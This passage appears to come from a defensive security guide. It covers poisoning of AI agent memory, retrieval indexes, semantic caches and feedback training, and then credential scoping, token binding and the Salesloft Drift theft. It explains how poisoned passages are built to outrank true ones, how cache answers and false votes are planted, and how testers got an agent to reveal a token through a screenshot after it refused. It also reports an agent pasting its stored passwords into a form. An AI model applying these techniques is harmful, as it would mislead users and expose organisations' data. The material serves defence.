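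Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA, unless the attacker gets into the victim's account with a stolen session. An attacker could still plant text in an email or web page that the victim's own agent reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for such text to enter memory. The text can tell the agent to remember something. It can look like the kind of fact the agent has been instructed to save. It can get into the summary the agent makes when a conversation grows too long, or into a reusable procedure the agent writes after finishing a task.

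Dash and colleagues tried 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same open model. On average across attack types, the false instruction reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. When it reached memory, it affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and adds its memory to the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool.

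Attacks on the summaries repeated a false statement across several documents so that the model would treat it as important and keep it. The statement entered memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. The retailer has a similar weakness if five tickets can contain the same false complaint about a kettle.

In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, poisoned memories changed 55% to 67% of undefended agents' answers to what the attacker wanted. Poisoned entries from other agents and tools did more harm than those from users. Some other attacks look less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes duplicates would prevent.

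### Five false entries among 60,000

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a handful of false passages can do harm even in a retrieval index, which is usually much larger than an agent's memory. For the attack to work, the search must return a false passage for the question the attacker has chosen, and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. The simplest version of the attack put the question itself at the start of the passage so that the search would return it. A language model then wrote about 30 words of plausible false information to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

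The researchers added five such passages per question to an index of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. Across 100 factual questions, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

Suppose the retailer's index has 60,000 entries, and five of them falsely state that customers needn't return a broken kettle to get a refund. The false share of the index is

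$$\frac{5}{60{,}000} \approx 0.008\%$$

The search picks the five entries closest to the question. When an employee asks whether the customer has to send the kettle back, all five false entries can rank first, and the model then reads nothing else on the subject. A random choice of five entries would include a false one only about once in 2,400 questions.

More generally, suppose there are $m$ false entries about a question and $k$ places in the prompt. Suppose also that $c$ true entries match the question better than the false ones do, and all the others match it less well. Then

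$$\text{false share of the retrieved text} = \frac{\min(m,\ \max(k-c,\ 0))}{k}$$

With $m = 5$, $k = 5$ and $c = 0$, the false share is 100%. If three true entries rank first, it drops to 40%. The size of the index doesn't appear in the formula because entries about toasters and delivery times rank too low to take these places. Adding 540,000 of them would cut the overall share of false data to a tenth of its previous value but leave the employee's answer unchanged. In line with this, when Zou and colleagues moved the same questions to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as large, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 95%.

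A large share of bad data can also do less damage than expected. In *RAGuard* (2026), attacks that poisoned 10% of a collection succeeded only about 10% of the time with an ordinary search model. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but an organisation that measured only the share of false texts would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

The formula also helps explain why retrieving more text can raise or lower the attack's success rate. In PoisonedRAG, the false passages ranked first, so retrieving more than five let in true ones and success fell. Sunil and colleagues saw success rise instead, because the true records usually ranked first and retrieving more let in false ones. They expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but that depends on how many of those records concern the same patient.

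*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks consistently became less effective when researchers added relevant, correct texts to the index. This is a reason for the retailer to write several clear passages about returns, although attackers have adapted to competing passages. The paper also found lower success rates for PoisonedRAG than the original paper reported, probably because of different model settings.

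Newer attacks often use one false passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one such attack, CorruptRAG. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), its passage presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. The model may read four true passages and still give the false answer because the false passage appears to correct them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that such a passage looks like a legitimate update. It could be hard to spot in a retailer's index, which probably contains many genuine corrections because the retailer's policies change.

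A reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together before choosing which passages to keep, gives some protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a reranker reduced how often a poisoned passage reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and added 100 to 200 milliseconds to each search. Combining the reranker with a search that also matches exact words lowered the rate to 67.3%, but 41.5% of attacks still succeeded. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) describes attacks designed to get past rerankers.

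These experiments let the attacker put his exact text into the index and assume he knows roughly what the victim will ask, which makes the attack easier than it would be in a real deployment. He usually doesn't need the exact wording of the question, since rephrasing the questions reduced PoisonedRAG's success only from 97% to 87%. Getting exact text into the index is a bigger obstacle. A thief with write access can do it, but a customer whose ticket is summarized first has less control over the final wording, and PoisonedRAG's success rates don't measure how many such passages would still work.

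### Answers reused for similar questions

A semantic cache saves money by storing a model's answers and reusing them when somebody asks a similar question. For a new question $p$ and a stored question $p_c$, it compares their embeddings $f(p)$ and $f(p_c)$ and returns the stored answer if

$$\text{sim}(f(p), f(p_c)) \ge \tau$$

The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. A low threshold saves more model calls but makes wrong matches more likely.

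Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, exploited this with an attack called CacheAttack. The attacker writes a malicious prompt and adds words chosen to bring its embedding close to that of a question he expects another user to ask. The service answers his prompt and caches the answer. When the victim asks the expected question, the cache returns the answer to the attacker's prompt without calling the model. The attacker needs only an account that shares the cache, not permission to edit it, so a stolen key for a gateway with a shared cache would be enough.

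In tests of the main version of the attack with 50 ordinary questions, the cache returned the planted entry for 83.1% of them, and 77.1% of the answers showed the malicious behaviour. The planted entry was returned for 78.2% of questions on AWS's caching service and 86.7% on Microsoft's. The team also built a trading agent with a shared cache. The attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and a victim who asked about market news triggered that order in the victim's own account.

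The attack is easier in the laboratory than in a busy service. The researchers chose the victim's question and asked it after planting the entry. If an honest user had already asked that question, the cache would probably hold a closer match than the planted entry. The attack also works better when the attacker knows which embedding model the cache uses. More than 92% of questions returned the planted entry when the attacker prepared the attack on the same model, but the rate could fall to about 50% with a different model.

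A planted answer disappears when the cache entry expires, perhaps after an hour or a day. Shortening that time reduces the damage but also the savings, and the attacker can plant the answer again. Adding a secret string to every question before computing its embedding lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. A separate cache for each user stops one user from planting answers for another, but it requires more model calls because users can no longer reuse answers to each other's questions.

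Protected caches may become faster. *LaCache* (2026) describes a cache that let through no attacks of one related type and took about as long per question as an unprotected cache. Until such designs have been tested more widely, the retailer could share cached answers to public questions, such as opening hours, and turn the cache off for anything that leads to a tool call.

### Votes and training examples

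Some developers train their models on users' ratings. An attacker can use these ratings to teach a model something false, even though he can't write the answers himself. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one way to do this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a positive vote whenever it produces the false one. When the developer trains on these votes, the model learns to prefer the false statement even when it isn't asked to choose at random.

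The researchers simulated this with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose false statements about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

As with indexes, the overall share of bad data was a poor predictor of the attack's success. A hundred malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones still led to a 73% rate for the false news. The researchers suggest that this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. A developer who relies on millions of honest users to outweigh an attacker may therefore have less protection than expected.

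However, multiple-choice questions made the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions, the model's answers mostly reverted to what it had learned before, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it repeated the false claims in 16% of answers. The attack worked better with insecure code, where 200 malicious ratings were enough to make the model switch off a security check in 60% of its programs. Strengthening a bad habit that a model already has may be easier than teaching it a new fact. An earlier paper, *FDI* (2024), also attacked code-writing systems through user feedback.

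A second training method had a much weaker effect, about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. The experiments also left out any filtering or limits that a commercial developer might apply.

An attacker has more control if he can edit the examples used in fine-tuning, which trains a copy of a model on an organisation's own data. Hillel and colleagues tested a similar situation by putting false answers directly into the training data instead of getting the model to produce them. With the same number of examples, the model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general test hardly changed, so a routine quality check would have missed the problem.

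An attacker who can only start a new fine-tuning job still has to get the application to use the resulting model. Changing a training file that the organisation already uses every month may work better, because its own staff will then deploy the altered model. Correcting the file afterwards doesn't repair that model, so the organisation has to return to an earlier one or train again.

### The instructions behind every answer

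System instructions tell a model how to behave in an application, and the application adds them to every request. An attacker who can edit them doesn't have to guess anyone's question or compete with true passages. In March 2026 the security company CodeWall said it had found a way to edit these instructions in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, one part of Lilli's programming interface accepted requests without a login and saved search queries to a database. The application handled the values safely but pasted the field names into the database command, which allowed SQL injection. CodeWall says its automated agent gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It also says Lilli's system instructions were in the same database, so an attacker could have used a single command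 to change the advice given to more than 40,000 employees.

CodeWall doesn't report changing any instructions. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the instructions or write access, which are the most relevant part of CodeWall's account.

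*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone not involved in the case, considers the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how far its access went. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and benefits from a dramatic story. Its account is slightly unclear, because it lists the instructions among the things its agent found "beyond the database" and then says they were stored in that database. The vulnerability is well established, but only CodeWall's account supports the claim that somebody could have rewritten the instructions.

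CodeWall adds that a changed instruction leaves no trace in the logs. The commentary rightly objects that this depends on whether the organisation logs database changes or keeps old versions. Either precaution would work for the retailer. It could store the instructions with the application's code, where each change has an author and a reviewer, and let the running application read them but not edit them. A manager who wants to change the assistant's tone would then have to wait for the next release, which is a small drawback.

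### What the guards cost

Giving each user a separate memory and cache stops one user from directly poisoning another's answers, but it also stops employees from benefiting from each other's work. The retailer could compromise by keeping personal notes separate and sharing only passages that somebody has approved. New entries would wait in a holding area, where only their creators could use them.

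If the assistant wrote 2,000 summaries a day and each took 30 seconds to check, reviewing everything in the holding area would take almost 17 hours a day. Most summaries don't need to be in a shared index, though. The retailer could leave them in each customer's file and review only the summaries that state a general rule, such as when to refund without a return.

Automatic filters take less effort but are unreliable. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for MINJA's queries. When given a description of the trick, it caught 131 of 135 in the patient task but none in the shopping agent. With a more general description, it caught 123 in the patient task but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate queries. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each new memory for trustworthiness. One model rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory empty. Another gave a perfect score to all 82 memories it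 accepted, 54 of which were poisoned. Dash and colleagues' best detector found 68% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 42.5% of those with no obvious instruction.

Reported attack success rates can also make a defence look better than it is. Most researchers count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refuses nearly every question can seem perfectly safe, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found that some defences stopped certain attacks but caused the attacker's answer to appear where it otherwise wouldn't have. A buyer should ask how often a defence refuses legitimate questions and how many correct answers it turns into wrong ones.

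Comparing an entry with a reliable record works better where such a record exists. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that the agent can't change to check any claim that one patient's data has moved to another. The retailer can likewise check a supposed returns policy against the official one.

Provenance means recording which caller, model and sources produced each entry. The search can then rank a passage that began as a customer's ticket below one from the policy team, or show the employee where it came from. A summary has to keep the origins of everything that went into it. Otherwise, a stranger's claim that the assistant has rewritten will look like it came from the company. Recording provenance takes some storage and a good deal of programming, and the provenance of old entries may be impossible to reconstruct. Like information-flow labels, provenance can't show that an entry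 is true or that a thief wrote it with a trusted person's credential.

The safest rule is to train only on ratings and examples that someone has reviewed. This slows down improvements and takes reviewers' time, so a developer might review only a sample. But a hundred ratings can matter even among 10,000, and a random 1% sample would probably contain only about one of them. The developer would do better to have reviewers look for many similar ratings about an unusual subject, and to limit how many ratings from one account can enter a training run.

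Versioned stores let an organisation return to an earlier state, and for text they need little storage. At 200 tokens per passage, the retailer's 60,000 entries take up about 48 MB, so a full copy every day for a year would need less than 18 GB, plus more if it also saved the embeddings. The bigger drawback is that if the retailer discovers poisoning after three weeks and restores the copy from before it began, it also loses three weeks of genuine entries. With provenance records, it can instead remove only the entries written with a stolen credential and any summaries based on them. Old copies are useful only if the credential that writes to the index can't delete them and the retailer keeps them for longer than it is likely to take to notice a problem.

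## Limiting what each credential can do

A thief can do whatever a stolen credential permits, so an organisation can reduce the damage of a theft in advance by permitting less. For the retailer, the work has five steps:

1. List every credential and name an owner for each.
2. Write down what each one gives access to, including stored files, agent memory, logs and the power to create more credentials.
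3. Remove access that nobody needs, and delete credentials that nobody uses.
4. Tie the remaining credentials to particular programs, networks and budgets, and shorten their lives.
5. Try actions that each credential should not permit, and check that they fail.

The second step usually takes the most effort, because the name of a key rarely tells an administrator everything it opens.

### What each credential gives access to

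Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend recording each connection's owner, environment, provider, type of login, permissions and expiry date, how sensitive its data is, and how to replace the credential. The retailer should add a column for the power to create other credentials. Its list might begin like this:

| Credential | Owner | What it gives access to | Can it create credentials? |
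|---|---|---|---|
| Support application's model key | Support software team | Models, and the files stored in its workspace | No |
| Gateway's provider key | Platform team | The same for every team behind the gateway | No |
| Index account | Support software team | 200,000 customer records | No |
| Refund account | Payments team | Refunds on any order | No |
| Audit key | Security team | Employees' chats, files and session transcripts | No |
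| Provider admin key | Finance team, for usage reports | Members, keys, limits and usage | Yes, directly or through a new member |

A finance team may need only usage figures but hold an admin key that also lets it change who belongs to the organisation. According to Anthropic, admin keys created in the Claude Console, where developers manage its API, have full access and no selectable permissions, so the team can't restrict a key created there. Other admin keys can be restricted. For example, OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* lists separate permissions for reading usage limits and changing them.

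The audit key may be the most valuable credential on the list. In Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for organisations' own staff, one read-only permission meant for security audits gives access to every member's chats, files and session transcripts. A key with this permission starts with the same characters as an ordinary model key, so someone who finds it in a configuration file could easily underestimate how much it exposes.

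Administrators also need to check whether a restriction applies to every means of access. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes a "limited developer" role whose members can't open agents' memory stores or download files in the web console. These restrictions don't apply to the API, and members can create API keys, so an employee who can't open a memory store in the console may be able to read it with a short program.

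A cloud permission can also include a less obvious power to create credentials. Customers can let Claude work in their Google Cloud accounts under its own identity. Anthropic warns them not to give that identity any general permission to issue credentials, because Claude could then obtain one that works outside Claude. Anyone who had taken control of Claude could do the same, and cutting off Claude's access would not cancel the new credential.

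A provider can list the keys it has issued but not the places where people have copied them. To find those copies, the retailer has to search its code, container images, configuration files and developers' machines, where thieves also look.

### Whose rights the assistant uses

The retailer's biggest decision is whether the assistant searches customer records with its own rights or with those of the employee who is using it. Suppose the assistant's account can read 200,000 records, and an employee can open the 400 that belong to her customers. Let $A$ be the set of records open to the assistant and $U$ the set open to her. If the assistant uses its own rights, anyone who controls her session can get it to read all of $A$. If it uses delegated rights, it can read only the records that are in both sets:

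$$|A| = 200{,}000 \qquad\qquad |A \cap U| \le 400$$

That reduces the exposure by a factor of at least 500. If 100 of her records are in an older system that the assistant doesn't connect to, the assistant can read only 300. The same limit applies when nobody has stolen a credential but a customer's ticket contains hidden instructions to collect other people's addresses.

Token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defines, is one way to delegate rights:

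1. The employee signs in, and the application receives a token that identifies her.
2. When the assistant needs a record, the application sends her token to the retailer's login system, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that works only for reading the index.
3. The login system checks that the application may act for her and issues a short-lived token. The token can name both of them.
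4. The index looks up what she may read, returns only those records and logs the request under her name.

The fourth step requires an index that can check which records each employee may read. If the index recognises only a single service account, the application has to filter the results itself. Filtering protects against an employee who tries to read records they shouldn't, but malicious code inside the application could skip it.

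Delegation also protects less well when an attacker can wait. Code inside the application sees the token of every employee who uses the assistant. If 50 employees with 400 different records each use it during a day, the code could collect up to

$$50 \times 400 = 20{,}000 \text{ records}$$

This is a tenth of the total, and 500 such employees would expose all of the records. A supervisor who can open 60,000 records exposes more in one session than the 50 employees do in a day, so the retailer should also check whether supervisors need that much access.

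Kenney and colleagues recommend per-user tokens over shared administrator tokens. The drawback is that an assistant limited to 400 records can't tell an employee how her colleagues handled a similar complaint. The retailer could put reviewed summaries without customer data in a shared index that everyone may read. A program that sorts tickets overnight doesn't act on behalf of a particular user, so it needs its own account, which should have access only to the new tickets.

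### Separate keys with fewer permissions

If five applications share one model key, a thief who breaks into the weakest gets the access of all five, and the retailer can't cancel the key without stopping the other four. Giving each application its own key avoids both problems. But keys in the same workspace still give access to the same files, so the support assistant and the finance team's document tool should also have separate workspaces.

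OpenAI lets users limit a key to read-only access or to chosen functions, such as sending prompts. The dialog for creating keys doesn't offer these choices when an administrator creates one for a service account, which is the kind of key a shared application should use. The administrator can limit that access another way, using short-lived tokens. Limiting a key may also make it less attractive to thieves, since nobody used the restricted AI keys in the Stony Brook decoy experiment to consume tokens. Darktrace's laboratory attack depended on the type of credential, because only some gave access to memory stores.

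Customers can take apart an application that runs on their phones and extract any shared key it contains. For apps on Apple devices, Anthropic offers App Attest, which uses Apple's system to check that an installation is genuine and then issues it a token. The token lasts an hour and only permits sending prompts, so a thief who copies one can run up charges but can't list the workspace's files.

### Tokens that expire

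With workload identity, the cloud service that runs a program vouches for it, so the program doesn't have to store a provider's key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability in June, and OpenAI has a similar system. The exchange works like this:

1. The program asks the cloud for a signed statement of which program it is. OpenAI's *Google Cloud* explains that programs on Google's cloud can get one without storing a long-lived key. On AWS, an administrator first has to enable the feature for the account, according to OpenAI.
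2. The program sends the statement to the model provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a rule that the retailer's administrator has written, such as "only the support application in production".
4. If they match, the provider returns an access token for a particular service account.
5. The program sends the token with each request and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

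OpenAI uses the format of RFC 8693, and Anthropic uses a related standard, RFC 7523. Some gateways support this too, including OpenRouter, which offers RFC 8693 exchange on its business plans. In all three cases, the exchange identifies a program but doesn't give the retailer's database the identity of the employee who made the request, so it doesn't replace the delegation described above.

The two model providers differ in several details that affect what a stolen token is worth:

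| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Longest life of a token | One hour | 24 hours, with a default of one hour |
| Access if the administrator sets no narrower limit | Everything the service account may do | The same as a workspace API key |
| Use for managing the organisation | Not possible | Possible with an administrator's permission |

As the second row shows, a short-lived token can still have broad permissions. At OpenAI, the administrator can restrict every token issued under the rule by adding permissions to it. The rule should also identify the program precisely. OpenAI allows a rule to accept every identity that starts with certain characters, but recommends exact matches. A rule that accepts any branch of a code repository would let anyone who can create a branch and run an automated job from it obtain a production token.

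An organisation can also set up workload identity and keep using its old key by mistake. Anthropic's software for developers checks for an API key before it tries workload identity, so an application with a forgotten key in its settings works normally and never requests a short-lived token. The retailer gets the benefit only after it removes the old key from the settings and deletes it at the provider. If a program can't use workload identity, the retailer can give the program's key an expiry date. Anthropic offers preset lifetimes from 3 hours to 30 days, and an organisation can set a maximum that rules out keys that never expire.

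How much an expiry date helps depends on how quickly the thief acts. A one-hour token copied at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. A one-hour expiry would have stopped whoever used an OpenAI decoy key in the Stony Brook experiment about a month after the last upload, but not the agent that carried out 94 actions on Amazon's decoy in under 13 minutes.

### Tokens that only one program can use

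Most access tokens, including those that expire quickly, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A bound token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular secret key. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) compares a bound token to a key paired with one lock, so a copy is useless on the thief's machine. Okta sells identity software that supports bound tokens, but the two common methods of binding tokens are open standards.

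Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in RFC 9449, ties a token to a private key held by the program that uses it. The program creates the private key and a matching public key, and the login system writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the web address and the time. The receiving service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid signature.

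The second method, defined in RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client does so too. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

OpenAI supports mutual TLS but doesn't bind its tokens to certificates. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, a program that logs in with a certificate must then send both the token and an accepted certificate with each request, but the service checks the two separately. A thief with only the token would fail, but one who also had another accepted certificate, perhaps from a different program at the same retailer, might succeed. OpenAI also doesn't check during the exchange whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, so if one is stolen,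 the retailer has to block it in its OpenAI settings as well as revoke it with the issuer.

Binding a token to a private key doesn't help if the program stores both in the same file, because a thief who copies the file gets both. Special hardware can hold the key and sign with it without ever releasing it. Malicious code inside the application could still use the hardware to sign, but only while it runs there.

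### Approved networks and hard spending limits

A simpler precaution is to accept a credential only from listed network addresses. This is easier for the support application than for employees who travel, because a program on a server usually has a stable address. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges per list, and a project's own list replaces the organisation's list. If the retailer removes a compromised office's address from the organisation's list, any project with its own list may still accept requests from that office.

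Certificates have a similar trap. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, uploading a certificate doesn't enforce anything until an administrator activates it.

Hard spending limits reduce the cost of LLMjacking. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, OpenAI can block requests once an organisation or project reaches its monthly limit, whereas alerts send a message but let traffic continue. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also covers limits for single keys. The block isn't immediate. At the $100,000 a day that Mandiant has seen, a thief spends about $69 a minute, so a hypothetical ten-minute delay would add about $690.

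When services share a project-wide spending limit, the theft of one key can stop all of them. If the support assistant and a developer's test script share a $5,000 project limit, a thief with the script's key can use up the limit on the third of the month and stop the assistant. A separate $100 limit on the test key would reduce the loss and keep the assistant running.

Anthropic sets spending limits by workspace, and offers monthly limits for individual users only in the workspace for its coding agent. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* says the default workspace can't have its own limit. A forgotten key in that workspace can therefore be used to spend up to the organisation's limit, which is a good reason to move production work to another workspace.

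Spending limits give confidential data almost no protection. The retrieval index of 10,000 passages in the earlier example holds about two million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a thief could send the whole index through a model for $10. The retailer's admin keys also need protection, because anyone who has them can raise the limits.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

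Many agents need credentials for other services, such as a code repository or an email account. A model that can see such a credential may reveal it. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests at Okta of the OpenClaw agent running on different models. In one test, they asked the agent to fill in an enquiry form for a fictitious pie business. It put its whole store of passwords and keys in the box for an email address, although nobody had asked for them.

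That agent was running on a small model without the usual safety training. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also revealed a token in a more elaborate test. The testers played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. They got the agent to display the token on the computer's screen instead of in the chat, reset the agent so that it lost the conversation, and then asked for a screenshot. Okta has a product to sell here too, but the screenshot is good evidence that a model's refusal to send a secret is a weak safeguard if the model can still read the secret.

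Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI test their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, which is meant to keep credentials out of the model's prompts and the agent's code. The agent's code sends a request and names a connector, a stored record for one outside service. The vault adds the credential only if the request goes to the address registered for that connector. The agent receives the service's response and never holds the credential.

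On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's isolated programming environment. In the first, they connected it to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and in the second, to GitHub. They searched the environment's settings and twelve common file locations for credentials, sent requests to services that repeat whatever they receive, and called an unrelated service to see whether the vault would send it the credential. They also tried to obtain a cloud identity from AWS and Google.

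All 16 security checks gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. GitHub recognised the account, although the code had supplied no credential. The repeating services returned no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it arrived without one. The requests for a cloud identity timed out, which shows that they failed on that day but does not prove that the environment blocks them.

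The FRED connection failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, and the vault was set to put it elsewhere in the request. Nothing leaked, and the researchers reported the failure as a mistake in the settings. But they scored it separately, so "16 out of 16" includes the successful GitHub login and leaves out the failed FRED one. The first experiment is also weaker evidence for the vault, because no login succeeded in it, and a vault that never sends a working credential will pass most tests for leaks.

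Sixteen checks of one product are a small sample, and the researchers didn't try to break in. They didn't test what happens if an approved service redirects the request to another address, or if an attacker controls the approved service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents or separates its customers. An independent team might have chosen harder tests.

The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, though the reasoning behind them is sound. If the retailer stores a refund credential in a vault, a hostile ticket can't make the model reveal the credential but can still make it ask for a refund. Kenney and colleagues therefore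 recommend that ordinary software outside the model also check each action. They base this on complete mediation, the long-established principle that a system should check every attempt to use a resource, and on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2020 guidance on "zero trust".

A vault also puts many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications. They note that the incident doesn't show that the intruder took or used every secret, but customers still had to replace theirs.

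### What narrower tokens would have changed at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves used tokens taken from Drift, a website chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. According to Salesloft's account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700.

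Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days, the thief listed the kinds of records it held, counted them and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August, the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the export. Salesloft cancelled the tokens three days later.

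Fewer permissions would probably have helped most. Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it. If the chatbot needed only to open new cases, a token without permission to read old ones would have prevented the export. If it also had to look up a returning visitor's cases, it would have needed only a few at a time, so Salesforce could have refused a bulk export. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that in the same campaign the thief also used Drift tokens to read email in Google Workspace. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and the thief got into very few.

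Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less. The thief could easily have finished the export before a one-hour token expired. About 109 hours passed between his first login and the end of the export, so he would have needed to return with fresh tokens. But when Salesloft cancelled Drift's access, it also had to cancel refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. A thief who had taken refresh tokens could have kept renewing his access.

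Okta was also a Drift customer, and the thief tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Salesloft had published the addresses that Drift used, so other customers could have set the same restriction. The restriction protected Okta again that autumn, when thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, another software supplier.

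Accepting requests only from approved addresses might not have stopped the thief if he had been more careful. He had been inside Drift's AWS environment, and a request sent from there could have come from an approved address. Bound tokens have the same weakness if their private keys are stored beside them. Both measures would still have forced him to keep working inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing him.

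The stolen support cases also contained other credentials, including 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues think the thief's main aim was to collect credentials, and they saw him looking for AWS keys and passwords in particular. The retailer's tickets could also contain credentials, which the assistant would copy into prompts along with the rest of the ticket. The application could remove anything that looks like a key before it stores the ticket.

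### Trying forbidden actions

The retailer's settings may not work as intended, so it should test each restriction with one action that should be allowed and a similar one that should be blocked, using test accounts and invented records.

| Credential | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Support application's token | A prompt from the application's server | The same prompt from a home connection |
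| Support application's token | Opening a test file in its own workspace | Opening a test file in the finance workspace |
| Employee's delegated token | Reading one of her records | Reading a colleague's record |
| Account for searching the index | A search | Adding a passage |
| Test user's personal key | A prompt while the user is a member | A prompt after an administrator removes the user |
| Key with a $1 limit | A prompt at the start of the month | Further prompts once the limit takes effect |

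The successful action matters because a broken connection would also block every forbidden action. The reason for each failure matters too, since a request can fail for reasons other than missing permissions. When a Claude Enterprise key lacks the right permission, Anthropic's service returns an error that lists the permissions the request needs. An error about a missing field, like the one from FRED, shows only that the request was malformed.

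These tests would reveal a certificate that nobody had activated, or a project whose address list had replaced the organisation's. They would also show that the limited developer's restrictions apply only in the web console. The retailer should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or a provider changes its permissions, because an old key may already have access to a new feature.

### Where the limits fail

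Expiry dates and network restrictions do little against malicious code inside the application, which can request new tokens from an approved address. Anthropic normally accepts a signed identity statement only once if it has a serial number, which stops a thief from reusing a copy, but code inside the application can request a new one from the cloud. Spending limits and narrow permissions still work because the provider and the database enforce them no matter how often the token changes.

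A gateway can undo the separation between teams. Suppose ten teams each have their own gateway key with a monthly limit of $1,000, but the gateway sends all their requests to the provider with one master key. A thief with one team's key can spend only $1,000 a month, but a thief with the master key can bypass the gateway's limits by going straight to the provider, and can also get every file the ten teams store in the workspace. The retailer can give each team its own project, credential and spending limit at the provider, and have the gateway send each request with that team's credential. Stealing one of these credentials would then expose only one team. Someone who controlled the gateway would still have all ten, but could spend no more than about $10,000 a month in total.

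Delegated rights protect least against an employee who misuses her own access. She is allowed to read the 400 records, so she passes every check on her identity, device and permissions when she copies them for a competitor. Limiting her to 60 records a day through the assistant would only slow her down, since she could still copy them all in seven working days.

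## Auditing outputs and usage

To catch an employee who misuses her own access, or a thief with a valid key, the retailer must record what they do and notice something odd. Output auditing means recording and checking what a model returns, who receives it and what they do with it. It rarely prevents the first leak, but it can stop a theft in progress and show what the thief took.

### What each record should contain

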